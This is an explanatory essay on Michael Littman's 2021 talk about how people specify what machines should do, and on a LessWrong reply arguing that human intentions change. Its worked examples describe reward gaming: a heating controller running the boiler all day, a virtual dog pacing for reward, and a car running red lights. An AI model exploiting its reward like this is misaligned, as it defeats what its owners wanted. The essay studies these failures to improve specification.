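# Michael Littman's "The HCI of HAI" and the 2021 LessWrong Reply to It

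## The 2021 talk and the question it asked

"The HCI of HAI" is a seminar talk that the computer scientist Michael Littman gave in 2021 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley. The title is short for "The Human Computer Interaction of Human-compatible Artificial Intelligence". Littman started from the basic question of how we get machines to do what we want. He surveyed the ways people tell machines what to do, from ordinary programming through several kinds of machine learning to approaches his lab was then developing. A day later, a summary and reply appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk. The reply's author liked the talk but doubted one of its premises, that people start with a fixed intention to communicate.

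Littman is a professor at Brown University known for his work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical score. He has won three best-paper awards and three influential-paper awards for work on reinforcement learning, probabilistic planning and automated crossword solving, according to *Michael Littman*, a short biography on a course website. He also co-directs Brown's Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative. More recently, he ran the Information and Intelligent Systems division at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research, and then became Brown's first Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's podcast page *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025).

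CHAI, the host, is the institute that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded and leads. Its objective, in the words of Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, is to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". Russell's complaint about the usual way of building AI is that people hand the machine a fixed objective and the machine then pursues it, whether or not they wrote down the right one. CHAI's alternative is a machine that starts out unsure what the person wants and has to find out. An audience there would have needed little persuading that telling machines what we want is hard. Littman had also spoken to it before, on "Reward Design for Cooperation", as CHAI (2019) reported in June of that year. (The letters HAI can mislead. Stanford has an institute that goes by them, and Stanford's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Michael Littman* was a different event, about the 2021 report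 of a long-running study of AI and society.)

### The terms

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use and direct computers. A household thermostat shows the kind of problem it deals with. Many people who come home to a cold house turn the dial up to 28 degrees, believing that the rooms will warm faster. With most heating systems they won't, because the boiler works at the same rate whatever the dial reads. It also keeps heating past the temperature the person wanted. Someone in HCI would ask what it is about the dial that makes people expect faster heating, and whether a different display would prevent the mistake, instead of just calling it user error.

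A *specification* is whatever a person gives a machine to tell it what to do, whether rules, rewards, examples or instructions. "Heat the living room to 20 degrees from seven to nine in the morning" is a specification. A *policy* is the machine's own rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "if the room is below 19 degrees, run the boiler; if it is above 21, stop". With a simple thermostat the two are nearly the same, because the owner more or less dictates the policy, but they differ once the machine works out the policy for itself.

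A *reward function* is one way of handing that job over. It assigns a number to each situation or action, and the machine tries to accumulate as much as it can. Suppose the owner of the house awards one point for every hour in which the living room is at 20 degrees or more, and takes away 0.3 points for every hour the boiler burns gas. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is then the process of learning a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time: the controller tries different schedules over some weeks and drifts towards the ones that score well. Formally, if the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the machine looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

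r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a point due in ten steps is worth about a third of a point now.

The owner's scoring rule can reward unwanted heating, even though it looks reasonable. In a cold week when the room is warm only while the boiler runs, every hour of heating earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 points and every hour without it earns nothing. If we ignore discounting over a single day, the best policy is to heat the house around the clock, for 16.8 points a day. The owner probably wanted two hours in the morning and five in the evening, which scores 4.9. The controller has correctly solved the problem it was given, but the owner is paying to heat an empty house. Awarding the point only when somebody is at home and awake would fix this particular rule, since every other hour of heating would then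 lose 0.3 points, but the owner has to think of that first.

The last term is *intent alignment*, the property of an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. A heating controller with this property would treat the scoring rule as evidence of what the owner wants. It might infer that nobody is likely to want a warm empty house, and check with the owner. It could still be intent-aligned if it concluded that the family had left when they were only sitting very still, because the term covers only what the machine is trying to do. Other definitions of alignment are broader. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. By that standard, the controller has failed if it misjudges whether the family is home.

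### Specification as a problem of human-computer interaction

For a long time, most RL research took the reward function as given. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, whose Berkeley lab was among those that moved away from this approach, said researchers used to pretend that the reward function "falls from the sky", perfect, and that the robot's only job was to maximise it. With that starting point, the interesting questions are all about the machine, such as how quickly it finds a good policy and whether it still finds one when the house has forty rooms.

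Treating specification as an HCI problem means also studying what people can express in a given format and what mistakes they make when they try. In the heated house example, one could ask thirty owners to write the scoring rule and count how many forget about the hours when nobody is in. One could then show half of them a preview of the schedule their rule leads to and see whether more of them catch the mistake. These are empirical questions about people, and improving the learning algorithm won't answer them. A better algorithm makes the forgetful owner slightly worse off, because it finds the all-day schedule sooner. Littman's talk drew on similar studies, in which non-programmers wrote if-then rules and volunteers gave rewards to a virtual dog.

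It also changes what counts as a fault in the system. If one owner in thirty leaves out the empty hours, that owner has made a mistake, but if twenty do, the sensible conclusion is that points per hour are a poor way to tell a boiler what one wants, and the designer should offer another. The format has to be both easy for people to use and something the machine can learn from, which is roughly what separates Littman's question from a plain usability study.

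A commenter under the reply pointed out that some researchers treat RL as a way of understanding intelligence in the abstract rather than as a means of communication, with no connection between the reward and anything a person values. They would count the round-the-clock boiler as a success. Littman's framing only makes sense if someone meant something by the reward function.

HCI researchers have since developed a similar idea. In *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) build on two concepts from the design theorist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and the actions a system lets them take, as when the owner wants cosy mornings but the controller accepts points per hour. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what the system has done, as when the owner learns about the all-day heating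 from a gas bill six weeks later. Terry and colleagues add a "Process Gulf", which arises when an AI does a task so differently from a person that the person can't easily steer it.

Terry later gave an MIT CSAIL seminar, *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, whose abstract lists "specification alignment" as its first aim. Users should be able to communicate objectives to an AI efficiently and reliably, and to verify that it interpreted them correctly. Going by the reply, Littman's talk was mostly about communicating objectives. Verification may matter as much, because an owner who can see the next day's schedule in advance doesn't need to write a flawless scoring rule.

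There is some friction between HCI and machine learning over which field took up this work first. *Who understands alignment anyway* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, says that many people in HCI bristled when the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan called for a new "human-centric engineering discipline", which sounded to them like the one they already worked in. The post concludes that HCI can help quite a bit with alignment. Littman came to the subject from machine learning, and his talk deserves credit for naming the older field, HCI, in its title.

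### What survives of the talk

No recording, slides or abstract of the talk appears to be public, so outsiders know about it chiefly from the reply. Littman reviewed a draft of the reply, which makes serious misreporting unlikely, but it is a paraphrase and deliberately covers only part of his scheme. It describes four ways of conveying an intention to a machine and leaves out the new approaches from Littman's lab that ended the talk. The reply's author made the diagrams and added some of the commentary in the summary. Somebody else at the seminar suggested picturing a space of all possible machine behaviours, from which a person has to pick out the desired ones. A reader can trust that the outline and examples are Littman's, but some of the reasons the reply gives for why a method fails may not be his.

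Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher, most probably wrote the reply, though the evidence is circumstantial. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021), posted on 27 April 2021, makes almost the same appeal to readers for financial support as the reply. It also raises a related objection, that people who model a human or a machine as an "agent" tend to assume its decision rule never changes. Attributing the reply to Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is almost certainly wrong, because the reply's author recounts a career in camera-based navigation, food-delivery robots and self-driving cars, while Byrnes spent the years before 2021 as a physicist at a research laboratory near Boston.

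### Littman on the risks of AI

Littman gave the talk at CHAI, but he was not worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In July 2017 Jeff Kaufman, who was trying to assess the risk from superintelligence, asked Littman why he thought work on it had little value, and wrote up the answers as *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). Littman thought people would probably build machines as smart as humans at some point, though he wasn't certain. He also thought this was very far off, both in years and in the amount of conceptual work still to do. He did not believe that deep neural networks and RL could get there without new ideas about how intelligence works. When he started using deep learning, he found it more brittle than he had expected, because the results he tried to replicate often depended on a whole set of parameters being in just the right range.

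From this he concluded that nobody could yet do productive work on the risk. He thought the people who tried were making consistent deductions that no one could test against the world, and that work is probably not progress if you can't tell whether it is. In a follow-up email he objected to treating intelligence as a physical quantity. Physicists can extrapolate from familiar conditions to a distant galaxy, he wrote, but he saw no justification for extrapolating similarly from more computation to more of whatever makes intelligence powerful.

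Deep networks and RL have advanced much further since 2017 than Littman expected, and with fewer conceptual surprises. But his view didn't depend entirely on that forecast. Kaufman asked him to suppose that ordinary engineering on existing techniques would be enough. Littman found this hard to imagine but guessed, though he was quite unsure, that he still wouldn't rank loss of control among the most urgent problems.

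The same conversation shows where the 2021 talk came from. Kaufman brought up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tried to turn worries about AI accidents into practical research questions. Littman had only skimmed it, but said that getting better at specifying what we care about was a great research problem that he was already working on. He valued this work as technology that would be useful now, but did not think it helped with long-term safety, since nobody knew what a human-level machine would look like.

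Worry about very capable machines has led other people to the same research problem. The Alignment Newsletter summarises a post by John Wentworth, *Alignment as Translation*, which argues that as AI systems come closer to knowing everything, the limit on their usefulness becomes the interface, meaning how we specify what they should do. The main difficulty there is the mismatch between the concepts people think in and the ones the system uses. Wentworth and Littman could agree on nearly all of the near-term work and still disagree about whether any of it applies to much stronger systems. Littman doubts that it does because we know too little about those systems, but that is a reason to be unsure and doesn't show that the work will be useless.

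His public tone has stayed relaxed. On the podcast in September 2025 he said of AI that "it's not magic" and "not an evil spirit", and that people are in charge: "Programs are not in charge, they're programs." He was talking to a general audience and trying to dispel unfounded fears. He also does this with songs, including one that explains overfitting (when a model memorises its training data) to the tune of "Thriller". His remarks do little to answer someone who fears losing control of AI, because that person's fear is that people might not stay in charge. According to Amii, he was known by then for research on making it easier for people to communicate their goals to machines and on building machines that interpret those goals better, which is also the subject of the 2021 talk.

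## Rules, rewards and demonstrations: how each way of specifying behaviour fails

### Direct programming

Littman's talk started with the oldest way to get a machine to do something, which is to write its rules. The person supplies the policy, and the machine carries it out without learning anything. Littman's evidence came from trigger-action programming, in which people with no training automate their homes by writing rules such as "if it starts raining, close the skylight". Such services, including IFTTT ("if this, then that"), already had millions of users in 2015.

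In the studies Littman described, most participants struggled with the difference between "if the dog goes outside while it is raining" and "if it starts raining while the dog is outside". Suppose each rule sends the owner an alert, on an afternoon with one hour of rain:

| Time | What happens | "Dog goes outside while it is raining" | "It starts raining while the dog is outside" |
|---|---|---|---|
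| 1:45 | Dog goes out, dry weather | | |
| 2:00 | Rain starts | | alert |
| 2:20 | Dog comes in | | |
| 2:40 | Dog goes out again | alert | |
| 2:50 | Dog comes in | | |
| 3:00 | Rain stops | | |

*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2022), which Littman co-wrote, defines an *event* as a change that happens at an exact moment and a *condition* as something that is true or false over a stretch of time. An owner who wants an alert whenever the dog is getting wet needs two rules, one for when the dog goes outside while it's raining and one for when rain starts while the dog is outside. With only the first rule, a dog that is already outside when rain starts at 2:00 can stand in it until 2:20 without the owner getting an alert. Most people would probably say "if it's raining and the dog is outside", which contains two conditions and no event. A system that checks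 every minute whether this is true, and acts each time it is, sends an alert every minute until the rain stops or the dog comes in.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, ran two user studies on this confusion. People interpreted the same rule inconsistently, and they made errors when they wrote rules to produce a given behaviour. Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, sorted the possible bugs into ten classes, then showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what each rule would do. One buggy rule orders a pizza if the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop, and keeps ordering for as long as the user stays within that distance. For most classes, the bug made the rule's behaviour harder to predict. These participants only had to read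 the rules, so the difficulty goes beyond finding the right words.

The word "if" may be part of the problem. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, rewrote rules so that "when" introduced the event and "while" introduced the condition. Participants understood these rules better than the same rules with "if". But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports that "when" by itself is about as unhelpful as "if", and that the form of the verb matters too. Zancanaro and colleagues also cite a survey in which over 300 online workers supplied 1,590 rules they would want in a smart home. Nearly 78% of the rules needed only one trigger and one action, and about 17% needed several triggers. Even a rule with one trigger can go wrong, though, as the pizza rule shows.

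People also have trouble fixing faulty rules. Zhang and colleagues watched thirty people debug a simulated smart home for a total of 84 hours. The rules were nearly right. One set kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shades while the occupants slept. Participants who edited the rules unaided often failed. Others did significantly better with software that proposed changes to the rules. They could mark on a timeline what should or shouldn't have happened, or the software could infer it from when they closed the shades by hand.

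The reply's author wasn't sure that this difficulty is the main reason to look beyond direct programming. These results support that doubt, because better wording and tools remove some of the difficulty while people still write rules. A more basic reason is that nobody can write the rules for many tasks. Even a professional programmer couldn't list the conditions under which a pattern of pixels shows a wet dog.

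### A written reward function

A written reward function fails when the machine scores highly by doing something the person never meant to reward, as with the boiler that ran around the clock. The talk's summary explains this with Goodhart's law: when we optimise hard for a measurable proxy for what we care about, we tend to get something unexpected and unwanted.

Some of this is noise. Suppose a behaviour's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. A behaviour that scores *s* then has an expected true value of *s*/2. A machine that searches longer finds behaviours with higher scores, and although half of each gain is error on average, the owner is still better off.

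The problem is worse when a very high score on the proxy no longer means the goal is being met. Someone who wants a pleasant garden and a contented dog might score a machine on the number of flowers still standing. A machine that searches a little for ways to raise the score teaches the dog to use the path, which also serves the owner's goal, but one that searches further keeps the dog locked indoors. The owner can add the dog's time outside to the score, but then has to account for damage to the neighbour's garden too. The reply's author thinks avoiding proxies is exceedingly difficult in all but the simplest situations.

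### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a person demonstrates the task instead of writing a reward function. The machine looks for a reward function that would explain each of the person's actions if the person were trying to maximize that reward, then acts to maximize the same reward itself.

The difficulty is that too many reward functions fit. For any behaviour whatsoever, we can define

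R(s, a) = 1 if action *a* is what the person did in situation *s*, and 0 otherwise.

A reward function that gives 1 at every step for copying the person, and never gives more than 1, fits the person's behaviour perfectly. The same construction would fit a person walking into a wall just as well. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

Less artificial candidates are just as hard to separate. Say a woman walks from her gate to her front door along a gravel path. She may want to get indoors without trampling the flowers, or she may enjoy gravel. A robot that learned from her would behave the same way under either theory until the day it could reach the door faster across bare paving. The usual remedy is a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each reward function is before the machine has seen anything. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two reward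 functions R₁ and R₂ after a demonstration D are

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = [P(D | R₁) / P(D | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both reward functions explain the demonstration equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior alone decides between them. Somebody therefore has to write into the prior that people care more about getting indoors than about gravel, which is much the same knowledge needed to write a good reward function. The reply concludes that IRL turns the problem of writing a reward function into the problem of writing a prior.

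That is right, but choosing a prior may be easier than writing reward functions. A prior that favours simple goals over long lists of approved movements can serve for thousands of tasks, while each task needs its own reward function. More varied demonstrations also help. If the woman crosses the paving on the day it's dry, the gravel theory becomes less likely. But only the prior can rule out the copying reward, because we can always extend that reward to cover the latest demonstration.

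IRL also requires a lot of computation. A garden of nine tiles, with five possible reward levels per tile, has 5⁹ possible reward functions, nearly two million. Testing one means computing how somebody who wanted that reward would behave, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Practical methods avoid testing them all, but the search is intractable in full generality.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, found in two experiments that people systematically change their behaviour when teaching a task instead of simply performing it. The woman at the gate might swing wide of the flower bed to show that flowers are off limits. A machine that wrongly treats this as an ordinary walk home could infer that she likes the far edge of the path, while one that treats it as teaching could learn more from the same walk.

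### Rewards that a person hands out

With direct reward, a person watches the machine as it learns and rewards or punishes what it does, so nobody has to write a reward function or supply a prior over reward functions. This is slow, because the person has to be there throughout and each response carries little information. Littman explained in the *Interactions* podcast episode "Creating Socially Acceptable Robots" that you tell the machine "Good job" or "That was terrible", but not what it should have done instead.

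Littman's example was a study in which people trained a virtual dog. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first two experiments, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the same data and added more. The dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles. The house is in the top right corner, and the four tiles at the bottom right are garden. The dog should walk up twice and then right twice, staying off the garden. After each move, the participant set a slider between a mild shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

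In the first experiment, 39 people judged all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. Ho and colleagues then asked what a dog seeking the most reward would do with each person's feedback. For 36 of the 39, they identified at least one loop that the dog could walk repeatedly for a net gain in reward. One six-step loop went up the path, back down through the flowers and out to the start. Its net reward averaged 1.20, after subtracting the punishments for trampling the flowers.

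Most participants followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded steps that were correct for the task and punished other steps. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, which created the problem Littman described in the talk.

A simplified garden shows how it arises. Suppose the dog gets its reward on entering a tile, the door ends the walk, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Each path tile is worth 1 and the door is worth 10. The dog can reach the door by crossing two path tiles, or it can pace back and forth on the path forever:

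Door: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² × 10 ≈ 10.98

Pacing: 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

So the dog never goes in. The two plans earn the same reward for the first two steps, after which the dog chooses between entering the door and pacing the path tiles forever. Pacing earns more whenever 1/(1 − γ) is greater than the door's reward. The door's reward would have to be more than 20 for this dog to go in, and more than 100 for a dog with a discount factor of 0.99. A time limit doesn't fix this either, because if the day lasts a few steps longer than the walk home, the dog can pace first and go in at the end.

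If the owner now subtracts 1 for each path tile, the direct route is worth −1 − 0.95 + 9.03, or about 7.08, and pacing forever is worth −20. But the deduction also makes shortcuts attractive. If the dog can reach the door by crossing a single flower tile, with a penalty of *F*, that route is worth 9.5 − *F*, which is worse than the path only if *F* is more than about 2.4. With a penalty of 2, the dog reaches the door promptly but tramples the flowers on the way.

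The reply calls this scheme, with a small penalty for path tiles and a large one for flowers, the "correct" reward structure, but it isn't the only one that works. If path tiles are worth nothing, pacing earns nothing, the direct route is worth 9.03, and a flower penalty of 0.5 is enough to protect the bed. The owner must avoid rewarding progress without penalising going back by at least as much.

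### Why people reward the dog this way

Almost everyone in the experiment set up a paying loop, so calling it user error isn't much help. Ho and colleagues argue that people use reward to communicate. Praise means "that was the right thing to do", and the teacher expects the dog to take it that way and not to start collecting praise. They describe a learner that would understand such a teacher. It starts with a range of policies π that the teacher might have in mind, and after each piece of feedback *f* on an action *a* in situation *s* it updates:

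P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × the product of P(f | s, a, π) over all feedback so far.

If praise is nine times as likely after a correct step as after a wrong one, one "good dog" raises the odds that the step was correct from even to nine to one. The learner has no reason to go back for more praise, because praise gives it only information.

A simpler explanation is that people don't notice the loops. Of the 39 participants, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they knew that a mixed sequence could be worth having, but this doesn't show that they saw how a dog could get one by walking a loop. The next experiment is more informative. Thirty-seven people trained a single dog over eight game days, and on the last day it walked the six-step loop in front of them. They still gave it 0.67 on average. When another 41 people saw seven days of perfect behaviour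 before the loop, the average was 0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Participants were weaning the dog off rewards, though they still gave some for correct steps. The evidence that people use rewards to communicate is therefore stronger for early training than for later training.

A further experiment with 80 people showed little difference between physical and verbal feedback. Half had a scale of physical rewards and punishments, from a shock to a biscuit, and half could only scold or praise. Loops that gave a net positive reward appeared for 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one. In the last set of experiments, people trained live learning algorithms, of which some maximised reward and others treated it as a signal. In one version, the learners appeared as preschool children. From these experiments, Ho and colleagues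 conclude that people have a strong bias towards communication.

If so, it makes more sense to change the learner than to retrain its teachers. Loftin, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014) had already built two algorithms that treat feedback as communication and allow for different training styles, including those of trainers who convey something by giving no feedback. This approach doesn't solve every case. The sixteen people who rewarded any step onto the path would praise a dog in the middle of it for going either way, so a learner that takes praise to mean "correct" can't tell from this which way the house is.

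### A place to state the rule

Unlike direct programming, none of the three learning methods lets us state a rule such as "don't go through red lights", as we would when teaching someone to drive. With a written reward function, we could penalise crashes and hope the car learns the rest. But suppose running a red light causes a crash one time in a thousand, a crash loses 1,000 points, and waiting at the light loses 2 points for the delay. Running the light loses only 1 point on average, so the car runs it. With IRL, we could stop at many red lights and hope the machine infers why. With direct reward, we could punish the car each time it fails to stop, but it might learn to take a long route with no traffic lights.

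In the abstract of *Programming Agents via Evaluative Feedback*, a talk for Sapienza University of Rome, Littman (2022) later proposed describing tasks in linear temporal logic, because traditional rewards can make behaviours difficult to express. This logic adds words about time, chiefly "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The traffic rule becomes "always: if the light is red, the car is stopped". The dog's task becomes "not on the flowers until at the door". Pacing forever breaks that rule, because "until" requires the dog to reach the door eventually, and the owner has no reward values to balance. The logic also distinguishes conditions from events. "It is raining" is a condition, while "it starts raining" is an event, expressed as "not raining now, and raining next".

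Some tasks can't be captured by any *Markov* reward, meaning one that depends only on the robot's current situation and action. Suppose a hospital robot has to pass people at two points in a corridor, A and B, and the staff don't mind whether it keeps left or right as long as it does the same at both. If "left at both" and "right at both" each earn the maximum reward, then left and right are both best choices at each point. A robot that goes left at A and right at B therefore also earns the maximum, even though the staff wanted to exclude that behaviour. The task is easy to state in temporal logic as "always left, or always right".

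A designer can get round this by including the side the robot used last time in its description of the situation, and then penalising a switch. So the limit applies to rewards over a given description of the world, and a richer description can remove it. Rewards can also treat some violations as worse than others, which a plain logical rule can't. A formula is either true or false of a whole history, so "always stop" is equally false of a car that slides through one red light on ice and a car that never stops.

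Trigger-action researchers have some evidence on whether people find such rules easier to write. AutoTap lets novices state properties they want their devices to have, translates these into temporal logic, and then writes or repairs the if-then rules. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes with it than when they wrote the rules directly. The benefit probably depends a great deal on the task. In a survey of 447 people who had to write declarative policies for a smart home, over 90% succeeded in some scenarios, and nobody did in others.

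## The reply: people rarely have a fixed intention to communicate

The reply's author liked that Littman's talk didn't assume people can write down the right problem for a machine to solve. The author warned that if few people study how an intention gets from a person into a machine, we will end up with powerful optimisers and little idea of how to tell them what we want. The author called Littman's move "popping out" a level, from solving the problem to asking how people state it, and credited CHAI with a similar move in its work on assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to infer.

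The reply's author next questioned an assumption that both the talk and assistance games seemed to make, that the person already has a fixed intention and only needs a way to communicate it. In the author's experience, this is rare in engineering because each attempted solution reveals something unforeseen and people change the problem in response.

The evidence comes from the author's career. An early job involved software that works out a device's position from its camera and motion sensors. The team assumed that the camera captures every pixel of a frame at the same instant, but phone cameras have a "rolling shutter", which captures each row slightly after the previous one. This mattered, so the team had to reformulate the problem. Later, the author and two co-founders started a company to build food-delivery robots, partly out of a love of robotics that they hadn't noticed. Once they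 noticed it, they changed some of how they pitched and hired. In a later job on self-driving cars, the intentions themselves kept changing. The author denies that "make money" was the fixed intention behind it all, and reports having repeatedly overturned even the largest intentions, about what to do with a life.

The longest example is a hypothetical wind monitor for paragliders. The builder puts a few prototypes out at paragliding sites, and when high winds knock them over, she makes a sturdier frame. The mobile network has longer outages than she expected, so she changes the code to wait for them to pass. Then she learns that paragliders want to know how much the wind speed varies as well as the current speed, and she changes the display. Finally she realizes that she wants the monitor to be a hobby project rather than a company, so she scales down her plans and stops pitching to funders.

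The author grants that we could describe her as having had one intention all along and struggling to communicate it, but calls this a stretch. In the author's view, each prototype changed her intentions "at the deepest level". An AI working with her should therefore help align her intentions and its own with "something that is bigger than either of us". The engineer's task would be to build machines that, combined with people, tend to end up somewhere good. The author admits this may sound too philosophical for a computer science department, but adds that people once thought the same about communicating intentions to machines.

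### Do assistance games assume a fixed intention?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal definition. A human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the world's state *s*, each player's action, and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The game starts with a random draw of θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees the result. The robot keeps a probability distribution over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts.

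In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. If every value of θ was equally likely beforehand, the robot would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 more, for a total reward of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that the human values them about equally, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. So the human does better by giving up a little reward at first to teach the robot.

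The author's criticism applies to this model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe θ as "static reward parameters" that only the human observes. Later work has kept much of this model. *AssistanceZero* (2025) enlarges the set of possible goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰, but each game still has only one, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective.

Assuming a fixed θ greatly changes what the machine concludes. Suppose the wind monitor's builder has only two possible aims, a company and a hobby, and each of her actions is three times as likely under one aim as under the other. An AI starts by treating the two aims as equally likely, then sees ten actions that point to a company and three that point to a hobby. If it assumes her aim is fixed, the last three actions cancel three of the first ten, and it still favours the company by 3⁷ to 1, or 2,187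 to 1. If it instead allows a 5% chance that her aim changes before each action, it puts the probability of a hobby at about 72%.

The charge is less fair to another Berkeley model, published two years before the reply. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who don't yet know what they like. In each round the human suggests an option, the robot picks one (perhaps a different one), and only the human finds out how good it was. Chan and colleagues prove that if the human always suggests whatever has gone best so far, a robot that goes along with the most frequent suggestion can leave the pair stuck with an inferior option for good. A robot that accounts for the human's learning will first try some options on the human's behalf. The human in this model has no finished intention to communicate, though how good each option is for them never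 changes.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let θ change in every round, but the whole sequence of changes must be fixed before play begins, so the players can't affect it. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well if the changes can depend on earlier rounds. The wind monitor is an example of this harder case, because the builder's aims changed in response to what happened to her prototypes.

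### Changed beliefs or changed preferences?

The builder's preferences may not have changed. Suppose the hobby is worth 10 to her and the company is worth *p* × *V*, where *p* is her estimate of its chance of success and *V* is how much she would value success. In January, *p* is 0.5 and *V* is 40, so the company is worth 20 and she pitches to funders. By June, the company is worth only 8 to her and she has stopped pitching.

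Suppose first that only her beliefs changed. She learned from the fallen masts and the outages how hard the business would be, so *p* dropped to 0.2 while *V* stayed at 40. An assistance game with a fixed θ describes her well in this case, because she wanted the same thing throughout, as long as the AI keeps track of what she believes. Now suppose that her preferences changed instead. She still gives the company an even chance, but success matters less to her, and *V* has dropped to 16. She makes the same choice between the company and the hobby in both cases, because it depends only on the product of *p* and *V*, which is 8 either way.

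A side bet would show whether her beliefs or her preferences changed. She would choose between $100 if a similar company run by somebody else succeeds and a lottery ticket with a 35% chance of $100. If her beliefs changed, she would take the ticket, because she now gives such a company only a 20% chance of success. If her preferences changed, she would bet on the company, since how much she wants to run one herself doesn't affect this choice.

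She may have learned what pitching to funders is like, a third possibility that the bet can't detect. If she would always have hated it, her January estimate of *V* was mistaken, and Chan's model covers her. But if she used to enjoy it and has stopped, her preferences changed. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the difference matters because when people learn about the world or themselves, an AI can still aim at what they would want if they were better informed. When their values change, the AI has no such target, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. To find out which happened to the builder, we would need to know how she would have felt after a week of pitching in January, which nobody can test by June.

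Most of the reply's examples look like changed beliefs rather than changed preferences. The rolling shutter, the falling masts, the outages and the paragliders' interest in variability were all facts that somebody got wrong or didn't know. The founders loved robotics from the start. The best candidates for changed preferences are the switch to a hobby, which we can read either way, and the author's changes of life plan. The examples therefore don't rule out fixed underlying preferences, but the practical warning still holds, since an AI that committed to the builder's January plan would be wrong by June.

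### Something bigger

Similarly, the examples convinced a commenter under the reply that an AI should know that intentions can change, but not that it should assume there is something bigger for those intentions to align with. The example of the AI that allowed a 5% chance of change supports the commenter's view. That AI adapted when the builder's goal changed from a company to a hobby, without any view on which was better, and an AI that simply took new instructions could have done so too.

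Such an AI does have to notice the change, which can be hard. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests models on months of simulated conversation in which life events change the user's preferences. In April 2026 the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Newer models may do better. This task doesn't require a higher target either.

The author answered that by "bigger" they meant "prior to", or "the cause of". They argued that it would be a mistake to extract someone's intentions at one moment and treat them as fixed, so we should build on whatever generates them. Examining a person's head sounds like a more promising way to predict how their intentions will develop than examining their left foot, but the author thinks even the whole body may not be enough, because the surroundings keep affecting every part of it.

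This is a good argument that we can't predict someone's future aims from the person alone, but it doesn't give the AI a goal. The causes of the builder's intentions include the weather, her sleep, advertisements, and the AI itself. If we knew them all, we could predict what she will want, but we still wouldn't know whether she'd be right to want it.

The author's other argument concerns corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct, change or stop it. The author thinks the implicit reason for wanting to be able to modify an AI later is that people slowly, with many detours, bring their intentions closer to what is actually good. The author offers this as a premise of corrigibility research, without claiming that it is true. It may explain part of the appeal, but a simpler reason is that the AI may have misunderstood us, so even someone whose aims never changed would want to be able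 to correct it.

Another commenter noted that this is hard to talk about because we speak of alignment *to* something. If that isn't the person's goals, we have few words for it beyond "good", unless we go back to something specific, such as the goals people would endorse after full reflection. The author agreed.

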